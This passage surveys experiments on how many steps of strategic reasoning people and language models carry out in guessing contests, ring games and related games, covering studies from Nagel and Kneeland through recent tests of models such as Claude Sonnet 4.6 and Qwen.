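| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

Each round of elimination leaves a range of picks, and a level-k player chooses one number in that range. The pick of 33.3 survives two rounds, so it is compatible with believing that Bob is rational. A level-1 player picks 33.3 without that belief, because she thinks Bob picked 50 without reasoning.

### Relying on another person's judgment

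*Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Randolph Beard and Richard Beil, 1994) tested only the first order of belief. Ann could take $9.75 for certain, which gave Bob $3, or let Bob decide. Bob could then give Ann $10 and himself $5, or give Ann $3 and himself $4.75. If Ann were sure that Bob would choose the larger payment for himself, she would let him decide.

Of 35 people in Ann's position, 23 took the $9.75, and they were probably right to. By letting Bob decide, Ann gains only 25 cents if he chooses the higher amount and loses $6.75 if he doesn't, so she needs to be more than 96% sure that he will. Ten of the twelve Bobs who got to decide chose the higher amount. At that rate, letting Bob decide was worth about $8.83 on average.

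When the certain amount was only $7, 57% confidence in Bob was enough to justify giving it up, and just 5 of 25 people took the safe option. When a bad choice by Bob would have cost him $2 instead of 25 cents, about half still took the $9.75. So people relied more on Bob when they risked less or when he had more to lose. As in the earlier calculations, a small doubt can change the best choice, and these people had some doubt. The experiment cannot show what Ann thought Bob believed about her, since Bob's best choice did not depend on those beliefs.

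### Guessing games

Nagel ran her contest with groups of 15 to 18 people, who each played four rounds and saw all the picks after each round. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13. The target was two thirds, half or four thirds of the average, depending on the group.

With a target of two thirds, the average first-round pick was 36.7, and none of the 67 players picked 0. Picks were more common near 33 and 22, which are one and two steps of reasoning from 50, than a random spread would produce. With a target of one half, picks clustered near 25 and 12.5. In both cases, almost half of the players picked a number near one of these two steps, and at most a tenth went three steps or further.

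The groups with a target of four thirds show most clearly that people were not eliminating strategies. That contest has no dominated picks to eliminate, but picks still clustered near 67 and 89, which are 50 multiplied by four thirds once and twice.

Picks fell from round to round in the groups with the lower targets. By the fourth round, the medians in the four groups with a target of two thirds were between 3 and 10. Nagel found that the players did not reason more deeply as the rounds went on. The most common pick was still about two steps down from the previous round's average. The players repeated the same short reasoning from a lower starting point, much like the learners discussed earlier who respond to recent play.

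Nagel's results provide little evidence about orders of belief in the theorem's sense, because strict elimination removes almost nothing in a contest with an all-or-nothing prize. The players who stopped at two steps did not necessarily reason badly, either. When the target was two thirds of the average, the winning number in the first round was about 25, so anyone who worked out the whole argument and picked 0 would have done worse than someone who took two steps.

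Costa-Gomes and Crawford's sixteen games avoid the problem with the prize, because a player's payoff depends on how close she comes to her own target. The ranges and targets are also uneven, which makes it possible to tell different ways of reasoning apart. For example, Ann might pick from 100 to 500 and want to match 0.7 times Bob's number, while Bob picks from 300 to 900 and wants to match 1.5 times hers.

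- At level 1, Ann expects the middle of Bob's range, 600, and picks 420.
- At level 2, she thinks Bob expects the middle of her range, 300, and so picks 450. She picks 315.
- If she removes Bob's dominated picks, which are those above 750, and then expects the middle of what is left, she picks 367.5.
- If she carries elimination through to the end, she picks 500, because only 500 for her and 750 for Bob survive.

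Costa-Gomes and Crawford compared the picks of 88 people with the exact numbers that each way of reasoning implies. For 43 of them, one way of reasoning matched their picks exactly in at least seven games. Twenty matched level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. None matched the rule of removing dominated picks and then expecting the middle of the rest.

The example also shows why one should not infer a player's order of belief from the number of rounds her choice survives. In this game each pair of rounds raises Ann's lowest surviving pick by only 5%, from 210 to 220.5 and so on. Ann's level-1 pick of 420 therefore survives 30 rounds of elimination, although at level 1 she has no belief that Bob is rational. The number of rounds a choice survives is an upper limit on the player's order of belief, and in some games her actual order can be far below it.

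### Ring games

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) used a design that gives a much tighter limit. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 coming after player 4. Player 4 has a strictly dominant action, which gives him a higher payoff than any of his other actions, whatever player 1 does.

There are two such games, which differ only in player 4's payoffs. His dominant action is a in one game and c in the other. Each subject played all four positions in both games, and the experimenter looked for changes of action between the two:

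| Position | Surviving action, game 1 | Surviving action, game 2 | What a subject needs in order to make this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 4** | a | c | rationality |
| **Player 3** | a | b | also the belief that player 4 is rational |
| **Player 2** | b | a | also the belief that player 3 believes this |
| **Player 1** | a | c | one more order of belief |

Player 3's own payoffs are the same in both games, so he has a reason to change his action only if he thinks about player 4. Kneeland assumed that subjects ignore payoffs further along the ring than their order of belief reaches. Someone who believes that others are rational, but has no belief about what they believe, should then choose the same action in both games when playing as player 2. Under this assumption, a subject who guesses the surviving action in one game is counted as a deep reasoner only if he also guesses the different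 surviving action in the other.

The *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015) lists the choices of all 116 subjects. Kneeland classified 7 as not rational, 27 as rational only, 31 as also believing that others are rational, 25 as also holding second-order beliefs, and 26 as holding at least third-order beliefs. So 71% of the subjects believed that others were rational, 44% held at least second-order beliefs, and 22% held beliefs of every order that this game can test. Of the 109 subjects she classified as rational, 79 matched the pattern for their class exactly and 30 deviated slightly.

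This ring experiment is probably the most direct evidence on whether people meet the elimination theorem's assumption. Almost everyone avoided strictly dominated actions, and most people relied on others to do the same, but only about a fifth behaved as the theorem predicts in every position. Even these 26 people may not have had common belief in rationality, since some of them would presumably have stopped changing their actions at the fifth or sixth position of a longer ring.

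Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that a game's structure can also distort the order of rationality that an experimenter infers from it. When the same people played several games, the correlation between their inferred orders in ring games and in guessing contests was 0.10, so people who appeared to reason deeply in one were only slightly more likely to appear to do so in the other.

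### Doubt or limited ability

A subject who stops at the first order may be unable to follow the chain any further, or she may follow it easily but not believe it. Both cases lack common belief in rationality, so the elimination theorem does not distinguish them, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do when she learns more about the other player.

Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, used modified ring games to separate limited ability from bounded reasoning about rationality. They call a player *strategic* if she has some method for playing, whether or not it maximises her expected payoff. Their example is a player who picks any action that could earn her exactly 6 because 6 is her lucky number. If a strategic player's actions are relabelled, she changes the label she picks to follow the payoffs.

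Ann and Bob play two games. Bob's payoffs are the same in both, but the labels on Ann's actions are swapped. Ann has a dominant action in each game. If Bob is sure she will play it, he makes one particular pair of choices. If he thinks she has no method for choosing, he has no reason to treat the games differently, so he makes the same choice in both. If he is 80% sure that she is rational and otherwise expects her to follow the lucky-number rule, he changes his choice between the games, but his pair of choices differs from the one he makes when he is sure. In that case he has thought about Ann's payoffs, so an inability to think about her cannot explain why he departs from the prediction.

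At least 60% of subjects showed such a gap. On average they earned more than the others, which suggests that their doubts about other people were reasonable. Friedenberg and Kneeland found that 88% of subjects fitted a simple model in which each expects others to be rational with some probability and otherwise to follow a rule of thumb, such as going for the largest possible payoff.

Experimenters can also remove subjects' doubt about whether their opponents are rational. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) had the same subjects play ring games and two-person guessing games against computer players and against the recorded choices of people. They told the subjects that the computers were fully rational. Against the computers, more subjects played the surviving strategy, and their orders of rationality were higher.

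Their orders were also more stable. Against the computers, about 38% of subjects had the same order in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than if the orders in the two games had been unrelated. Against recorded human choices, the share did not differ significantly from chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning may be a persistent trait. A difference of 6 points seems weak support for that, though it suggests that beliefs about other people account for some of the inconsistency.

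Limited reasoning ability matters too. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner (2020) had each subject play both sides of a two-person guessing game and collect both payoffs, so no subject had to wonder whether the other player was rational. Even so, 69% failed to pick 0 for both sides, the best pair of choices.

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, argue that people take another step of reasoning only if it seems worth the effort, so depth is not a fixed trait and should rise with the stakes. Their subjects each asked for between 11 and 20 tokens, received that number, and got a bonus if they had asked for exactly one token less than their opponent. Raising the bonus from 20 to 80 tokens leaves each step of the reasoning unchanged, since asking for one less than the opponent is worthwhile in both cases.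 But subjects asked for lower numbers when the bonus was higher, which means they had taken more steps.

The experimenters also varied the opponent, telling subjects, for example, whether they faced a student of mathematics and science or of the humanities, or someone with a high or low test score. Subjects took more steps of reasoning against opponents they thought more sophisticated. A choice in one such game therefore shows how far a person thought it worth reasoning against that opponent for that reward, but not how far she could have reasoned or what she would believe about someone else.

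### What people say while they reason

All of the evidence so far comes from choices. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski (2014) recorded subjects' reasoning by putting them in teams of two. Each member proposed a choice and sent the other a single message arguing for it. Both then made a final choice, and one of the two counted for the team. Since the message was the only way to influence a teammate, subjects had a reason to explain their thinking.

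In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 72 students. In the contest with a target of two thirds, the average proposal was 36.6, almost the same as in Nagel's first round. Before seeing the proposals, assistants read the messages and noted how many steps of reasoning each message contained and where the reasoning started.

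Only 8 of the 72 students argued by repeated elimination, and only 3 identified 0 as the equilibrium. Eleven did not reason about the others at all. In their messages, 35 students guessed how unreasoning players would choose, and these guesses averaged 57.6. Only 13 were exactly 50, the starting point that researchers usually assume. In this game, the guesses matched what the unreasoning students proposed.

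In a second game they did not match. Subjects saw a row of ten boxes numbered 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. They received the number in their box, plus 20 if they had picked the box just to the left of the other team's. A level-1 player expects the other team to pick 20, the highest number, and so picks 11, the box next to it. A level-2 player picks 12, and the choice doesn't reach 19 until level 9. But most subjects picked 19 or 20.

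It is unlikely that so many people reasoned through nine steps. Wang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 31 students who did not reason strategically proposed 20, and that the strategic students' beliefs about such players were also spread over several boxes. Someone who expects the other team to pick 18 reaches 19 in one step. Researchers who count steps from the wrong starting point will therefore get the wrong number. Ring games avoid this problem because a dominant action gives the chain of reasoning a fixed starting point.

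### Language models facing opponents of known depth

Experimenters can tell a language model exactly how its opponent reasons and run the same test hundreds of times. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents from level 0 to level 9. They first looked for games in which every level makes a different choice, because in some common test games level-0 and level-2 players choose the same thing. A correct answer in those games does not show how many steps of reasoning the model took.

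They used four games:

- In the request game, each player asks for a number from 50 to 70 and gets 24 extra for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.
- In the auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. Level 0 bids nothing and each further level bids one more.
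- In the demand game, each player demands part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower demand still earns 80% of its amount. The levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on.
- In the five-player ring, a player gets a number from 1 to 20, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's or 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. The levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

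A model can get through the first three games by continuing the pattern in the first two numbers. This does not work in the ring, where the choices jump back up at the fifth number.

In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out the level from those. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model made the choice scored as correct, first with the level described and then with past choices only:

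| Model | Request game | Auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| **Qwen 3.6 27B** | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| **DeepSeek v4 Pro** | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the level was described, three of the models were right in most trials, even at depths that few people in the ring games or guessing games reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, but it was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. Beyond level 4, it usually played one level too low.

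To find the cause, Zhang and Sarkar read the chains of best responses that the models wrote before answering. Sonnet's individual steps were almost always correct, but its chains were too short. The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The prompt describes what the opponent assumes for levels up to 3, but only names the level from 4 on. Sonnet began to fall short at about that point, as if it were playing at the opponent's level instead of one above. Zhang and Sarkar note that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the greater depth.

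### Working out the opponent from past play

The scores fell sharply in two of the games when the models had to infer an opponent's level from past choices. Part of this drop seems to come from Zhang and Sarkar's scoring. Their simulated opponents usually make the best choice for their level but sometimes err, and they make errors that lose a lot of payoff less often than errors that lose a little. The scoring accepts only the best response to the choice the opponent would make without errors. A model can therefore lose points for a good answer if it best-responds to the whole record, errors included.

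In the auction, for example, a level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22%, and 3 about 7%, by Zhang and Sarkar's formula. The scoring treats a bid of 2 as correct, although against that opponent it earns about 7.4 on average and a bid of 3 earns about 8.1. In the demand game, the errors are more varied because demanding a little less lowers the payoff only slightly. Against a level-1 opponent, the scoring accepts only a demand of 18, which earns about 5.9 on average, whereas a demand of 15 earns about 10.5.

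This matches the pattern of the models' errors. In the auction, between 78% and 90% of answers were within one level of the accepted answer, but at most 18% were exactly right. In the demand game, where the best response to the record is several levels away, accepting answers one level off barely raised the scores. In the request game, an error costs the opponent a large bonus, so the past choices are almost all the same, and the models' scores stayed high.

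So the low scores do not show that the models failed to understand their opponents, but some errors were real. When the past choices in the request game called for asking for 50, the lowest number, the models mostly identified the opponent correctly but asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. The models were right more often when they wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet did this in only 6% of trials and was right in 40% of those, compared with 19% of the rest. Those trials may have been easier, so this does not prove that the reasoning caused the improvement.

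Zhang and Sarkar's results show that the models can carry out up to ten steps of reasoning when they know how many to take, which most people in the experiments above did not do. Their prompts specify what the opponent believes, down to a level-0 player who does not reason, so the results don't show what a model assumes about an opponent that nobody has described. None of this measures whether a model has common belief in rationality.

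### Models in the guessing contest

Players of the guessing contest must answer that question themselves, so several researchers have given the contest to language models. Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had models play the classic versions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that those models picked about 18 on average, while people picked 37. Most of the models also picked lower numbers when the prompt described more sophisticated opponents, as Alaoui and Penta's human subjects did. But the models failed to pick 0 in the two-player version, where it is the dominant choice and they did not need to think about the opponent.

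Teo himself tested older and smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He had 30 copies of each model pick a number and compared their choices with those of Nagel's subjects. The people's choices spread over several depths of reasoning, but the copies of any one model clustered at one or two numbers. Making the model's output more random only widened the spread around those numbers.

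Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models tended to pick lower numbers, but the largest picked 44.44 at every setting. Teo treats the models as level-k players, but 44.44 does not fit that reading well, because the first two levels pick 33.3 and 22.2 when they start from 50. It is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the highest number left after two rounds of elimination. The model may have followed the textbook argument for two rounds and then given that number as its answer. The 3-billion-parameter model picked about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters with four bits each and about 44.5 with eight bits, so it is hard to infer a stable depth of reasoning from a single model's pick.

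People's choices also depend on who the opponent is. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had the same subjects play a guessing contest against other people and against language models. Teo (2026) reports in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that the subjects picked significantly lower numbers against the models. They seem to have expected the models to reason further than people do. If so, people may hold the first order of belief in rationality more readily when the opponent is a machine.

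### Reasoning or recall

The guessing contest has appeared in textbooks, articles and lecture notes for thirty years, usually with its answer, 0. A language model that picks a low number may have worked through the elimination, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that models mainly repeat such answers on well-known games, but presents this as a hypothesis and proposes tests for it.

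One test of reasoning is to change the payoffs of a familiar game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, one can raise the reward for cooperating against a defector until defection no longer dominates. A model that still defects because the game resembles the prisoner's dilemma is relying on recall. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis et al., 2026) uses this kind of test, and Zhang and Sarkar report that the models kept playing the familiar strategy after the equilibrium had moved.

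In a second test, *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie and colleagues, 2026) replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables. According to Zhang and Sarkar, the models' performance fell sharply, which suggests that much of their apparent skill at named games is recall.

Zhang and Sarkar built their own games partly for this reason. They changed the numbers in the request game so that the published solution no longer applies, and they invented the five-player ring. Three of their four models chose correctly in 71% to 87% of ring trials when the prompt gave the opponent's level. Neither recalling a solution nor continuing a simple pattern can explain that result. Together the studies suggest that models can reason through an unfamiliar game when the prompt specifies the kind of reasoning to use, but tend to fall back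 on familiar answers when a game resembles a familiar one. All of these models predate the strongest ones of autumn 2026, so newer models may do better.

Recall also limits what one can conclude about a model's beliefs from its choices. Two models might both pick 0 in the squared-distance game because they have read that 0 is the answer. Their choices match the elimination theorem's prediction, but neither choice depends on what the model expects the other to do. To test whether a model's pick depends on its expectations, one would have to tell it that its opponent is careless and see whether the pick rises.

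### Whether models act on their own beliefs

The theorem also assumes that each player best-responds to her own beliefs, and it is unclear whether language models do. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of their games, a model repeatedly plays an opponent who chooses between two actions with fixed probabilities that the model does not know. The payoffs are random, so the solution can't have been in the model's training data.

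They estimated the model's belief about the opponent by asking the model and by training a simple statistical predictor to infer the belief from the model's internal activity just before the model chose. The predictor's estimates were more accurate than the model's answers. They then worked out the best response to each estimated belief and compared it with what the model did.

Llama's choices earned only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Best-responding to the belief about its opponent's play read from its internal activity would have raised its expected payoff in about 95% of games and closed 96% of the remaining gap to the best possible play. The models also failed to make full use of the beliefs they stated when asked, partly because they tended to favour one action's letter regardless of the payoffs.

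These models were often not rational by the elimination theorem's definition, however good their beliefs were. Information that a predictor finds inside a network is not necessarily a belief that the network uses, but this objection does not apply to the beliefs the models stated. A more important limitation is that the prompts asked for only a single letter, so the models could not work through the payoffs in writing.

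Zhang and Sarkar's models could write out their reasoning before choosing, and they almost always chose the best response to what they had written about the opponent. So when a model has room to reason, its mistakes seem to come more from its belief about the other player than from its response to that belief. The same is true of most of the people in Kneeland's ring games.
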